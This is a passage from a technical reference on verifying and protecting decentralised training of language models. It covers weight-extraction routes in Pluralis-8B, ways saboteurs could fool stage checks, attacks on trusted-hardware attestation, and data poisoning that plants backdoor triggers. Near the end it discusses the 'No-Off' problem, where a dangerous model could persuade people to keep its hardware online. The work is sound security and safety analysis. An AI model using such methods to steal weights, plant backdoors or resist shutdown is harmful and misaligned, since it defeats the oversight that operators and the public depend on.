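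The table combines figures from Solberg, Xia and colleagues, Merbaum and colleagues, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*.

| System and model | What it proves | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Cost compared with the computation itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion weights | A pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 803 seconds | Under 200 kB | Over 1,000 times (this reference's estimate) |
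| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | One new token after a prompt of 1,024 | One H100 | 58.8 seconds alone, about 9 seconds each in batches of 24 | About 18.8 MB | 71–93 times |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | About 135 MiB | 41–50 times |
| *VeriLoRA*, 3 to 13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step | One A100 | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for commitments | – | About 1,000 times |

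Sable is the only one of these systems that doesn't hide the weights. Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one, but it isn't always instant. A FlashProve proof takes about 21 seconds to check, and a Sable proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a checking time of 2.36 seconds for zkLLM with a model of 7 billion weights. The same paper proposes checking a random path through the network, which takes far less computation but reveals the weights on that path.

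Xia and colleagues give several reasons why the proofs take so many computing resources. Proofs need exact arithmetic modulo a prime, but a GPU's fastest circuits work on short floating-point numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes in total. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

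VeriLoRA's factor of 1,000 understates the overhead of proving ordinary training, because its fine-tuning leaves most of the weights fixed. Full training changes all of them, so the prover also has to prove a gradient for every weight and make a new commitment to the whole stage. Liang and colleagues cite a proving time of about 15 minutes per training iteration for an image model with only 10 million weights, and they conclude that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical. Their own system instead proves how well a finished model performs on texts that an auditor picks after the model is fixed. This takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, counting only the main operations. The proof doesn't show which peers did honest work during training.

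For a pipeline, Sable's speed would mean about 2 seconds to prove one text's forward pass through a stage of the Pluralis model, while the pass itself takes about 0.04 seconds on the same card. Recomputation by a replica costs only as much as the original work. A network could prove random samples, as it can recheck random batches. Proving 1% of forward passes at Sable's cost would add 41–50% to the work of those passes. But proving 1% of training steps at 1,000 times their cost would add ten times the original work, and even one step in a thousand would double the bill. If the work costs 80% of the payment, the deposit at that rate would have to be at least 799 payments. (These figures are this reference's own.)

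Proofs also restrict how the model computes. Sable requires a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which for Qwen2.5-32B raises perplexity by 8.3%. Song avoids this by checking ordinary floating-point results within a tolerance, on a random sample of the computation. In Song's default setting, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, measured by compute, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315. The default limit may be acceptable for a customer checking that a provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model, but a saboteur could do a lot of damage to a training run while staying within it.

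### What a proof can't hide

A zero-knowledge proof hides stage 2's weights from the verifier but not from the owner of 2A, who runs that stage. Requiring a perfect proof with every output therefore doesn't make it any harder for a thief to collect stages by leaving and rejoining under new names.

Proofs do help indirectly, because the network no longer needs an honest majority in each stage, or even one honest replica. It needs only enough replicas to cover for machines that drop out. In the earlier network of 32 stages, a 10% coalition made extraction practically certain with the 17 replicas that safe voting required. With two replicas, the chance of extraction over a million morphing steps would be about 3 in 100,000, and with three it would be about 14%. These figures are this reference's own calculation from the formula of Long and colleagues, which assumes that peers don't save old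 copies.

### Splitting the work with a trusted machine

To hide a stage from its own host, the network has to keep at least part of the weights off the machine. The protocol of Jain and colleagues does this with a trusted machine, Charlie, and an untrusted one, David. It splits each weight matrix into a sum,

$$W = W^C + W^D.$$

Charlie keeps the small, valuable part $W^C$ and David gets the rest. The researchers find the split with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of importance. They give Charlie the most important pieces.

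Suppose

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W^C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad W^D=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the input is $(3,2)$, written as a column on the right of the matrix. David could learn about Charlie's part from the true inputs and outputs of each layer, so Charlie adds a random mask, say $(4,7)$, and sends $(7,9)$. David multiplies this by $W^D$ and returns $(16,23)$. Charlie has already computed what $W^D$ does to the mask, which is $(11,15)$, and subtracts it to get $(5,8)$. Adding Charlie's own part, $W^C(3,2)=(12,6)$, gives $(17,14)$, the same as $W(3,2)$. Charlie then applies the layer's other functions and masks the result for the next layer.

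To catch false results, Charlie uses Freivalds' check from the left. Before the run, Charlie picks a secret row, say $z=(2,3)$, and computes $zW^D=(8,5)$. David's answer passes because $2\times16+3\times23$ and $8\times7+5\times9$ both equal $101$. With $k$ secret rows per layer and $L$ layers, a wrong final result passes with probability at most $L/p^k$.

The masks are one-time pads. If the mask is uniformly random modulo $p$, the masked vector reveals nothing about the true one, so the proof that David learns nothing more about Charlie's part requires no unproven cryptographic assumption. The proof does assume that the split is safe, meaning that David's part is of almost no help in rebuilding the model. The researchers choose the split with a heuristic, which they test in a companion paper.

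Charlie must hold $W^C$, the masks, their products with $W^D$, and the secret check vectors. Whoever prepares these also needs $W^D$, and so has the complete weights. Every masked input needs a fresh mask and another multiplication by $W^D$, so most of Charlie's multiplications still have to be done, just earlier. That suits a company that prepares masks on its own servers overnight for use on customers' devices the next day.

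It suits training among strangers badly. The protocol covers only inference, and every weight update would make the stored products out of date. Charlie would have to prepare new masks for every token, which takes about as much arithmetic as David's forward pass. Updating the check vectors would be easier under plain gradient descent, because $z(W^D-\eta G)=zW^D-\eta\,zG$, and Charlie can compute $zG$ from the activations and their gradients. Muon's factored update has no such shortcut. (This assessment of training is this reference's own.)

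Network traffic is another obstacle, because the two machines exchange data for every masked matrix product. For one text of 4,096 tokens in the Pluralis model, a masked message of 32-bit numbers would take almost seven seconds over a 100-megabit connection (this reference's calculation). Agora's compression wouldn't help, because masked numbers look random.

In each stage, Charlie could be a trusted machine like those Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend. The organiser would then hold the whole model and do much of the work, and the volunteers would do multiplication.

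### Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption

Secret sharing removes the need for one trusted machine. Each weight is split into two or more random-looking shares that add up to it and sit on different machines, and nobody can learn the weight unless all the holders of its shares collude. The machines can add secret values without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply two of them, and other functions usually take several rounds of messages. Splitting each weight between two machines at least doubles the storage and arithmetic. For the same text of 4,096 tokens, each machine would have to send at least one masked activation matrix for every matrix product, in every layer and in both the forward and backward passes. Sending each matrix would again take almost seven seconds (this reference's estimate). Basic secret sharing also assumes that the holders follow the rules,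 so the network would need a further check against false results.

With homomorphic encryption, a single machine computes on encrypted weights without being able to read them. Merbaum and colleagues say that this can take orders of magnitude more computation than the original work. It also doesn't prove that the machine did the right calculation. Program obfuscation would let a machine run the model in a form that conceals the weights. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that an obfuscated version of a simple function, the AND of 32 bits, takes 23.5 minutes to prepare, 11.6 gigabytes to store, and 77 seconds to run.

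Checking the work may be faster if the model doesn't also have to be hidden from the machine that runs it. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) use methods for hiding a customer's data to verify the result as well, and find that this is typically faster than zero-knowledge proofs.

### Chips that vouch for their software

Trusted hardware addresses both problems at close to normal speed. An enclave is a region of memory that the processor encrypts and closes to all other software, including the operating system. Newer server processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way. A confidential GPU extends the protection by exchanging only encrypted data with the protected software and blocking access from the rest of the computer.

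Remote attestation lets a distant party check what is running inside. In a network, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the stage software starts, the chip computes a hash of it.
3. The network sends a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash and an encryption key whose secret half never leaves the enclave.
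4. The network checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against the approved software.
5. If both are right, the network encrypts the stage's weights with the enclave's key and sends them.

From then on, 3C accepts only messages that an approved enclave has signed. If the chip works as intended, 2A's owner can't replace the calculation with random numbers, so nobody has to repeat it. The owner can still switch the machine off or delay messages.

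Attestation could also hide stage 2's weights from 2A's owner. They reach the machine encrypted, and the approved software never writes them to disk unencrypted. The software can also delete the morphing transforms on time, which a network otherwise couldn't make a stranger do. This doesn't require whole-number arithmetic or a new proof for each update, so the same protection works for training.

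Song points out that attestation moves trust to the chip manufacturer's root keys, firmware and protection against side channels, and that it works only with particular GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such chips. They expect custom hardware good enough for international verification to take six to ten years.

### When the attacker owns the machine

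In October 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on these protections, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory modules, at a cost of about $50 to under $1,000. Some of the attacks exploited the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value, which lets an observer recognise repetitions and work back to secrets. The researchers extracted signing keys used for attestation, which an attacker can use to sign a false statement that approved software is running in a genuine enclave. TEE.fail also showed that a forged processor attestation undermines confidential GPUs that depend on it, even if the attacker never breaks into the GPU.

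Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Customers who rent a server in a guarded datacenter may accept that answer, since they mainly worry about other customers and remote intruders. In a network of strangers, the peer owns the machine, can open it at leisure, and may gain a valuable model by doing so.

By this reference's reasoning, a thief with one stolen key could run a fake enclave on an ordinary computer, present a valid attestation, and receive a stage's weights in readable form. If the network relied on the chips instead of morphing, the thief could then collect every stage by rejoining under new names, as in an unprotected network. Limiting each chip to one stage would mean the thief needed many keys, but the network would have to be able to recognise a returning chip. The network could also reject keys it knows are stolen,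 but a thief has no reason to reveal the theft. If the network had stopped rechecking outputs, it would also lose its protection against false results.

Many volunteers couldn't take part anyway. Nvidia offers confidential computing on datacenter and some professional cards but not on its GeForce gaming cards. Intel has dropped its enclaves from newer consumer processors, and AMD supports encrypted virtual machines only on its server chips.

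| Design | Whom the network has to trust | Cost | Does it cover training? | Does it hide a stage from its host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nobody, apart from the cryptography and whoever fixes the first commitment | 41–93 times the computation for the fastest inference systems, about 1,000 times for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and small models so far | No |
| Masking, as in SLIP-SEC | The machine that holds the valuable weights and whoever prepares the masks | A multiplication in advance for each input, and heavy traffic | No | Mostly |
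| Trusted hardware | The chip's maker, and anyone with physical access to the machine | Close to normal speed, but on more expensive machines | Yes | Yes, unless the host breaks the chip |

A network wouldn't have to require trusted hardware for every stage, because a thief needs nearly all of them. It could keep the first stage, the last, and a run of adjacent middle stages on attested machines in guarded datacenters, and leave the rest to home computers. Those are the stages that Blagoev and colleagues found hardest to rebuild after a crash. A thief could still try to train replacements from what the neighbouring home computers send and receive. (This arrangement is this reference's own suggestion.)

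## What running networks have chosen

Pluralis already keeps the first and last stages of a model away from home computers, though without attested chips. In the public run that produced Pluralis-8B, the company ran those two stages itself and admitted volunteers only to the five in between. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public runs: Node0-7.5B in September 2025 (36.6 billion tokens), Pluralis-8B in May 2026 (531.8 billion) and Pluralis-13B in September 2026 (62.4 billion). Of two other networks, IOTA reruns the work of individual stages, and Covenant-72B gives every participant the whole model. None of these networks has yet shown both non-extractability and stage checking in a public run.

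### Who held the stages of Pluralis-8B

The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Only Pluralis's own machines took part in the first 5,000 of its 60,000 training steps, with eight in each of the seven stages. The company then opened the run to the public and admitted about 60 outside machines at a time. By the end, 176 operators had contributed 330 machines. Avraham and colleagues report how the stages were staffed after the opening, and how much computing power each had midway through the run:

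| Stage | Layers | Pluralis machines | Outside machines | Computing power (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6, plus the token table | 8 | None | 4,030 |
| Each of the five middle stages | 4 | 4 | About 12 | 5,345–5,711 |
| Last | 6, plus the output layer | 16 | None | 8,061 |

Volunteers therefore ran about 58% of the machines that held weights. Pluralis probably still supplied somewhat more than half of the computing power, if its machines in the middle stages were the same type as those at the ends (this reference's estimate). A Pluralis dashboard page published on 19 May put the company's share at 92%, but volunteers had only begun to arrive by then.

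Pluralis, the organiser, had at least four machines in every stage throughout, so it could have assembled the full model at any moment. Its machines also saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps. The excludability ratio was therefore zero for Pluralis. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, which is true if each machine is counted as a separate party.

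The same was true of Node0. Its stages didn't advance in lockstep, so Pluralis saved each stage's weights at set times instead of at set step numbers, as Snewin explains in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. The company wanted to be able to load these checkpoints into ordinary datacenter software for evaluation and fine-tuning, which requires putting all the stages together.

Pluralis seems not to have released the weights of any of the three models. Keeping them private is ordinary trade secrecy and is little evidence of whether a contributor could have extracted them.

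### What a volunteer could have collected

A contributor who kept leaving and rejoining had a good chance of collecting all five middle stages of Pluralis-8B. Agora's gatekeeper, the Authorizer, assigned each new arrival to a stage that needed more machines. The five stages stayed almost equally full, so a single machine's assignment was close to random. Collecting all five would have taken between 11 and 12 arrivals on average.

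Rejoining was normal. Of the 208 clients that got in, 106 did so more than once. The median wait was 5.8 hours, and the slowest tenth waited two days or more. Eleven waits of 5.8 hours take less than three days. Even at two days each they take about three weeks, and the public part of the run lasted five. (The calculations here are this reference's own.)

A thief with five machines might have finished in a day. The thief wants them in different stages, and the Authorizer will tend to put them there if they join one after another, because it fills the emptiest stage first.

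A thief may have been able to take weights from Agora without being admitted, because newcomers download their stage's weights while they wait in the queue. In the startup log that Pluralis' *Running Agora* gives for a later version, the download finishes before the network grants access. If nothing stops a machine from leaving the queue at that point and applying again, a thief can collect the weights of multiple stages without processing any batches.

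The copies would not have matched perfectly, because the weights were still changing when the company stopped training. It stopped after 60,000 of a planned 154,900 steps, when the step size was still about 63% of its peak. But three days at this run's speed is fewer than 5,000 steps, and further training could probably close a gap that small.

The thief would still have lacked the first and last stages, which contain 12 of the 32 layers. Experiments on crash recovery suggest that these are the hardest stages to rebuild, so withholding them was the model's main protection against its contributors. This defence is crude, but it doesn't depend on anyone deleting weights, and a thief can't get around it by rejoining. However, the organiser has to run both stages, which used 30% of the network's computing power.

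That protection may shrink. Avraham and colleagues note that they could open the first stage to contributors too, because a change in how they store the weights has made it about as light as a middle stage.

### Morphing was off, and compression would weaken it

Avraham and colleagues list neither morphing nor SENTINEL among the settings for Pluralis-8B, and they mention Unextractable Protocol Models only as an extension of the basic idea. The run almost certainly didn't use morphing, because it used AdamW, whose running average of squared gradients can't be transformed to match a change of basis. Pluralis Research's description of the newer architecture doesn't include morphing either.

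Switching it on would take more than a new optimizer, because Agora's compression gets in the way. Activations in Pluralis-8B have 5,120 numbers per token, but the stages send only about 51. The model's design keeps the part of the activations that training can change within a 51-dimensional subspace, which all the stages share. If $F$ is a fixed part that both sides can work out from the text, and $U$ is the shared matrix that describes the subspace, a stage sends

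$$C = (X - F)\,U,$$

and the next stage recovers the activations exactly as $X = F + C\,U^{\top}$.

The rest of this argument is this reference's inference. Two stages are compatible whenever the second can correctly process the $C$ that the first sends, however their weights have changed. To make old copies incompatible, a morphing step therefore has to change $C$, say to $CT$. But then $T$ is only a 51 × 51 matrix with 2,601 entries, whereas a transform of the full activations would have 26 million.

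This compression helps a thief in two ways. Somebody who has recorded the same text on two dates would need about 51 tokens to solve for a bridge matrix, instead of 5,120. And a thief with mismatched copies of all seven stages could freeze the stolen weights and train only the bridge matrices at the six boundaries, which together have fewer than 16,000 entries. The estimate by Long and colleagues that extraction takes at least 60% of the original compute came from models without this compression, so it shouldn't be applied to Agora without a new test.

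Networks that run over home connections can't drop the compression. Their designers could compress less or look for a disguise that isn't a simple matrix, but either would be a new design.

### Checking the software instead of the work

Node0 checked that participants were running the right code, which Snewin calls a weak form of verification. Checking the results of each stage was left for later. In May 2026, during the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis' *Overview* still listed defences against adversarial peers as future work for Agora.

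The Authorizer in Pluralis-8B checked that each new machine ran an unmodified copy of the software, had enough memory and a fast enough connection, and could identify itself. It then issued a signed credential that expired after a short time unless renewed. Once Pluralis knew that a machine was misbehaving, it could expel the machine by not renewing its credential.

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no channel for confirming that an admitted machine is doing its work. Checking the software is also weak when the computer belongs to the person being checked. Without trusted hardware, a determined owner can show the network the approved program and run another one (this reference's inference).

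The other rules concern reliability. Pluralis' *Fault Tolerance* describes how the network drops machines that repeatedly fail to deliver their share of the weights during averaging. A machine that sends nonsense on time breaks none of them. Alerts for a diverging loss or exploding gradients would have shown Pluralis that something was wrong, but not necessarily which machine was causing it.

By this reference's reading, a dishonest contributor could also have distorted the averages by sending false weights and inflating its sample count to give them more influence. Only Pluralis's machines computed the averages, so a contributor couldn't tamper with the results that others received. But contributors supplied the weights to be averaged, and each set counted in proportion to the number of samples its contributor reported processing.

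Nobody seems to have seriously damaged the Pluralis-8B run. It finished with a training loss of 2.41, and for the first 27,000 steps its loss was only slightly higher than that of a comparison run on a dedicated cluster. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, so the result is good evidence that training can survive unreliable volunteers, but it's weak evidence about hostile ones because sabotage would have earned an attacker very little.

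### Could Pluralis have rerun the work?

Pluralis had four machines in every middle stage, so it could have rechecked volunteers' batches without giving the weights to anyone new. However, replicas in Agora don't hold identical weights, which makes rechecking harder.

Avraham and colleagues compared replicas of the same stage every 500 steps and found that they differed from one another slightly more than the stage's average weights had moved since the previous comparison. In a separate test with a model of about a billion weights, they let one replica run the forward pass for a batch and another run the backward pass. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher than when the same replica ran both. All of these machines were honest, so a tolerance wide enough to accept one honest replica's gradients as a match for another's would probably also accept a good deal of cheating.

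Pluralis would do better to rerun a batch with the volunteer's own weights. A middle stage takes up about 3.6 gigabytes, which a home connection at the minimum upload speed of 100 megabits per second can send in five minutes. The volunteer would publish a hash of its weights at each step, and Pluralis would ask for the weights behind a few of those hashes at random. No stranger would gain a stage from this. The volunteer would have to keep old weights and messages until Pluralis had chosen, but with morphing off there are no transforms to protect. (This proposal and its figures are this reference's own.)

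### Losing the machines in the middle

In Node0 and Pluralis-8B, workers never sent activations to one another. Separate programs called trainers, which needed no graphics card and held no weights, carried every message between stages. A trainer also kept the activations from each boundary until the backward pass finished. SENTINEL's verifiers would sit in the same position. Pluralis-8B had 745 trainers, so its layout already suited statistical checks, but it did not run them.

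But trainers slowed the network down. Every batch had to return to its trainer after each stage, so a model with more stages needed more round trips, and more trainers to hide the delay. Pluralis-13B tested the replacement design, in which machines send their output directly to the next stage.

A central Metadata Store keeps a signed record of which machines are present and how far each stage has progressed, but batches don't pass through it. The signatures show which machine wrote a record, but not whether its activations are correct. When a machine receives a batch, it replies that it has accepted it, is busy, or has dropped it. The sender uses the timing to estimate the receiver's speed.

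The change helps secrecy in one way, because a thief who breaks into a single machine can no longer see the inputs and outputs of every stage.

To bring SENTINEL back, each machine could send a copy of its messages to a verifier. A typical volunteer in Pluralis-8B processed about 80 forward passes a minute. At 6.7 megabits per compressed message, copying the activations and their gradients would take roughly 18 megabits per second, which bandwidth would allow. The harder problem is that 2A could send correct activations to the verifier and garbage to 3C. To catch this, 3C would have to report a hash of what it received, and the verifier would have to check it against 2A's copy.

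Alternatively, 3C could keep the running averages and do the checking itself. But 3C is also a stranger and might accuse an honest neighbour, and it sees only the batches sent to it. Both designs are this reference's suggestions, and either would need testing on compressed messages.

### IOTA reruns the work

IOTA, from the company Macrocosmos, is built on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. Before IOTA, each contributor there trained a complete model and competed for the reward. Quinque and colleagues wanted to let people with smaller machines join and to end the winner-takes-all payments that encouraged contributors to hoard their models. They don't promise that the trained model's weights will be non-extractable.

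Their paper describes the design as of May 2025, just before the planned launch on 2 June. A validator copies the full weights of one randomly chosen miner at a time, so it can collect stages as it moves from miner to miner. The paper's simulations suggest synchronising several times an hour. At three times an hour, a validator would on average have held every stage of a 32-stage model in less than two days, by this reference's calculation.

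Quinque and colleagues write that miners, validators and the coordinating program push all their data to a "globally accessible database", and that miners upload their full weights to shared storage when they merge them. If any participant can read everything there, that participant can download the whole model. "Globally accessible" could also mean only that participants anywhere in the world can reach the parts they need.

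The check itself has a blind spot. Validators compare their results with the miner's by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

which measures direction and ignores length. A miner that doubles every activation still scores a perfect 1. The error isn't harmless, because each later layer adds a correction of about the usual size to an input that is now twice as large, so all the later layers count for less. Comparing the lengths as well would fix this. (The example is this reference's own.)

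IOTA checks averaging separately, using Butterfly All-Reduce. The $N$ miners of a stage split the weights into $N(N-1)/2$ pieces, one for each pair, and both miners in a pair average the same piece. Two honest miners get the same result, so a miner that disagrees with all its partners is probably cheating. In an example with 50 miners, the ten dishonest ones are easy to identify.

Miners can collude by telling one another which pieces they have, although Quinque and colleagues argue that they can't because each knows only its own pieces. Ten colluding miners among 50 would share 45 of the 1,225 pieces, or 3.7%, and could submit matching false averages for those (this reference's calculation). The method doesn't give any miner the weights of a second stage, since all the miners involved already hold the weights.

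### Finding cheats by their losses

Quinque and colleagues also propose CLASP, a check that needs no weights, though they left it out of the first release. The coordinating program sends each batch along a random route and records the route and the final loss. A miner that corrupts activations tends to appear on routes with high losses.

The test used a simulated network with five miners in each of five stages. Honest routes had an average loss of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a bad miner raised both by 10%. The bad miners stood out, and honest miners in the same stage as a bad one looked unusually good because routes through them avoided it.

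Like SENTINEL, this method could work in a network meant to keep its weights non-extractable, and it doesn't require a verifier between the stages. In Agora's new design, the machine that starts a batch already receives the batch's loss. That machine would also need to know the batch's route, and the method would depend on the last stage reporting the loss correctly.

However, the simulation assumed the effect it was meant to detect. It did not run a language model, and real attackers can be subtler. A false activation gradient is a particular problem because it travels backward after the loss is computed, so it damages the weights of earlier stages without affecting that batch's loss. By this report's reasoning, a record of losses alone would miss the same kind of attack that SENTINEL missed.

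### Covenant-72B gives everyone the model

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights also trained in a public run on Bittensor, appeared in March 2026. It uses data parallelism, so each participant trains a full copy and submits an update to the whole model. A system called Gauntlet scores each update.

The validator has the model too, which makes this simple. It measures the loss on some text with the current weights $\theta$, applies the participant's update $\Delta$, and measures the loss again:

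$$\text{score} = \ell(\theta) - \ell(\theta + \Delta).$$

A useful update lowers the loss and earns a positive score, whereas random numbers don't. The validator also checks whether the update improves the model more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. It should if the participant trained on the assigned text, so this check makes it harder to get paid for a copy of another participant's update.

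The validator checks whether a participant's update lowers the loss on the validator's text. This measures whether the work helped, without repeating it. Small rounding differences between machines don't matter, and the validator doesn't need to know how the participant produced the update. The test is incomplete, because an update can lower the loss on that text and still plant a hidden behaviour.

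Giving up secrecy also removes most of the difficulties of a pipeline. Adding validators or replicas exposes nothing new, and old checkpoints can stay available for late disputes. No part of the model is lost if a participant disappears, and outsiders can test the finished model.

This approach has two drawbacks. Participants need far larger machines, because training a full copy takes about 1.15 terabytes of memory at the usual 16 bytes per weight. That rules out a home computer with one graphics card. Contributors also can't rely on exclusive access to the model for income, since anyone can run it once it is finished, so Bittensor rewards them with tokens instead.

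A pipeline could borrow the scoring without letting anyone hold the whole model. To judge an update from 2A, the network could send the same text through the pipeline twice, once with 2A's old weights in stage 2 and once with its new ones, and compare the losses. This takes two forward passes for each test and requires honest machines in the other stages. It would reveal a useless update, but not false activations that 2A had sent to 3C along the way. (This adaptation is this reference's own, and nobody appears to have tried it.)

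| Network | Weights a peer holds | Who could assemble the whole model | Non-extractability | Checks of a stage's results | Both shown in a public run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | One stage | Pluralis | Not shown | None, only of the software | No |
| Pluralis-8B | One of the five middle stages | Pluralis | Not measured; volunteers never received two of the stages | None, only of the software | No |
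| Pluralis-13B | One stage | Probably Pluralis | Not shown | None described | No |
| IOTA (2025 design) | One stage | A patient validator, and perhaps anyone who can read the database | Not promised | Yes, by rerunning randomly chosen miners | No |
| Covenant-72B | The whole model | Everyone | Given up by design | None needed; validators score updates to the whole model | No |

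## Inspecting and stopping a model that nobody holds

Because the weights of Covenant-72B are public, outsiders can test the model, examine its internals or retrain it. If a network kept its weights non-extractable and checked each stage's computation, outsiders could do much less. They could be sure that the arithmetic was right, but a model can be unsafe even when its arithmetic is right.

### Honest work on poisoned text

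Suppose someone posts 250 web pages that pair a secret phrase with gibberish, and the pages end up in a network's training data. Machines 1B, 2A, 3C and 4B process them correctly. Replicas that rerun the batches get the same results, the activations look normal, and a zero-knowledge proof for any stage would be valid. The finished model still produces gibberish whenever a prompt contains the phrase.

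*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The same amount would be about one in every 1.3 million of Pluralis-8B's training tokens (this reference's calculation). The hidden behaviour in these experiments was only producing gibberish, so the results don't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data.

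Long argues that Protocol Learning removes the risk of poisoned models because the design, data and algorithms are all public. In the October 2024 essay, Long ranks this openness above access to the weights. Openness helps because once somebody suspects a trigger, anyone can search the data for it. An auditor could also check that the network trained only on the published text. This check matters because in Agora's earlier design the trainer programs picked the text for each batch, so a dishonest one could have slipped in its own (this reference's inference). But the 250 pages in the example are part of the published text, and nobody reads hundreds of billions of tokens, so somebody still has to look for hidden behaviour in the model itself.

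### What inspectors need

Some safety tests need only the model's answers, while others need its activations, gradients or weights. The table gives this report's own assessment of how a network could run each kind of test without giving anyone a full copy of the model.

| Test | What it needs | How a network could run it | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests, such as dangerous requests and attempts to get around safeguards | Queries | The inspector buys access like any customer | The model's answers |
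| Probes, which look for signs of a property such as deception inside the model | Activations from at least one boundary | Replicas apply the probe and report a score | The scores |
| Efficient searches for a backdoor's trigger | Gradients of the output with respect to the input | Forward and backward passes, as in training, but with no update | Input gradients, which reveal more about the model than answers do |
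| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | A version of the model that can be trained | Each stage trains a temporary copy or a small add-on | The altered model's answers |
| Tracing how a behaviour arises across many layers | Weights and activations from several stages | Replicas do the calculations on request | Potentially much of the model |

Queries alone are a poor way to find a backdoor. If the trigger is a random sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about two quadrillion possibilities. Gradients help because they show which changes to the input bring the model closer to a suspicious output. A pipeline already computes gradients during training, so it could use them to search for triggers without showing the inspector any weights.

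Morphing complicates the use of probes but doesn't rule it out. A simple probe is a list of numbers $w$ that turns a token's activations $x$ into a score, $xw$. After a morphing step, the activations become $xT$, and the old probe no longer works. However,

$$(xT)(T^{-1}w)=xw,$$

so the replicas can multiply the probe by $T^{-1}$ just before they delete the transform. If they report only scores, the inspector learns nothing about $T$. Sending the updated probes to the inspector would be riskier, because some interpretability methods use many thousands of directions at once, enough to work out the whole transform.

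Even ordinary test questions carry a risk. Inspectors like to repeat the same questions so that they can compare results over time, but repeated text is just what a thief needs to solve for a bridge matrix. Inspectors would have to use fresh questions each time or accept the risk. (This analysis of probes and repeated questions is the reference's own.)

Fine-tuning tests are harder to arrange. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may comply after a little further training, and inspectors want to know how much training that takes. To measure this within a network, the peers would have to train a version without safeguards. Each peer would hold only part of that version, but if enough of them kept their parts, they could go on running it together.

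In all these tests, the inspector also has to know that the peers are running the model that customers use, since a dishonest group could answer the inspector's queries with a safer model. If the group publicly committed to each stage's weights, checks on the computation would let the inspector confirm that inspectors and customers get the same model.

### What the designers of morphing concede

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes "the ability to inspect or disable model weights". They say this prevents safety evaluations and content moderation, and could help people host harmful services without fear of takedown or forensic analysis. As a remedy, they suggest that a diverse group of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use, while the network continuously publishes measurements that outsiders can check.

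They concede slightly too much, since queries still work and replicas could run some of the other tests. But the remedy is only a suggestion. A peer in the middle of the pipeline sees only activations, so somebody would have to give the monitors access to customers' questions and the model's answers. The monitors would also be part-owners who earn more when people use the model more. Outside inspectors would have less reason to overlook a problem, but the network would have to agree to run their tests.

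For now, the organiser can assemble the model for an inspector, as Pluralis could have done with Pluralis-8B. That would not be possible if a network kept the weights from everyone, including its organiser.

### The No-Off problem

A company can switch off its own model within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both for every customer. Anthropic objected that the government had evidence of only a narrow way around one model's safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on that model 18 days after Anthropic withdrew it. The episode shows that a central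 off switch works, but people who distrust governments or large companies may see the episode as a reason not to have one.

Long calls the lack of an off switch the "No-Off" problem and considers it the most serious long-term risk of Protocol Learning. The model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. If it were dangerous and could influence people, it could persuade more of them to contribute hardware. Contributors would also lose income by leaving, and a highly capable model would earn them a great deal. Long concludes that stopping the model would require all participants to withdraw their machines within a short time.

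This overstates how many have to leave, because a pipeline stops as soon as any one stage has no machines. In the earlier network of 32 stages with five replicas each, the five machines of a single stage would be enough. If half of all the machines left at random, there would be a 64% chance that at least one stage had none left. The survivors could restart the model only if somebody had kept a copy of that stage, and with morphing an old copy wouldn't fit the current neighbours. They might still rebuild a middle stage through further training. (The figures and the argument are this reference's own.)

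The replicas that make a network reliable also make it harder to stop. A network that kept few replicas to prevent theft would be easier for a government or vandals to shut down.

### Sabotage as an emergency brake

Long also argues that weak checking would leave outsiders a way to intervene. If a network relies on occasional rechecks and deposits, people who consider a training run dangerous could repeatedly join, send false gradients and forfeit their deposits until the training failed. This would normally make no economic sense, but it might be worth the money in an emergency. If near-perfect checking became cheap, this method would stop working, and Long suggests that physical action, such as cutting communication lines, might then be the only option.

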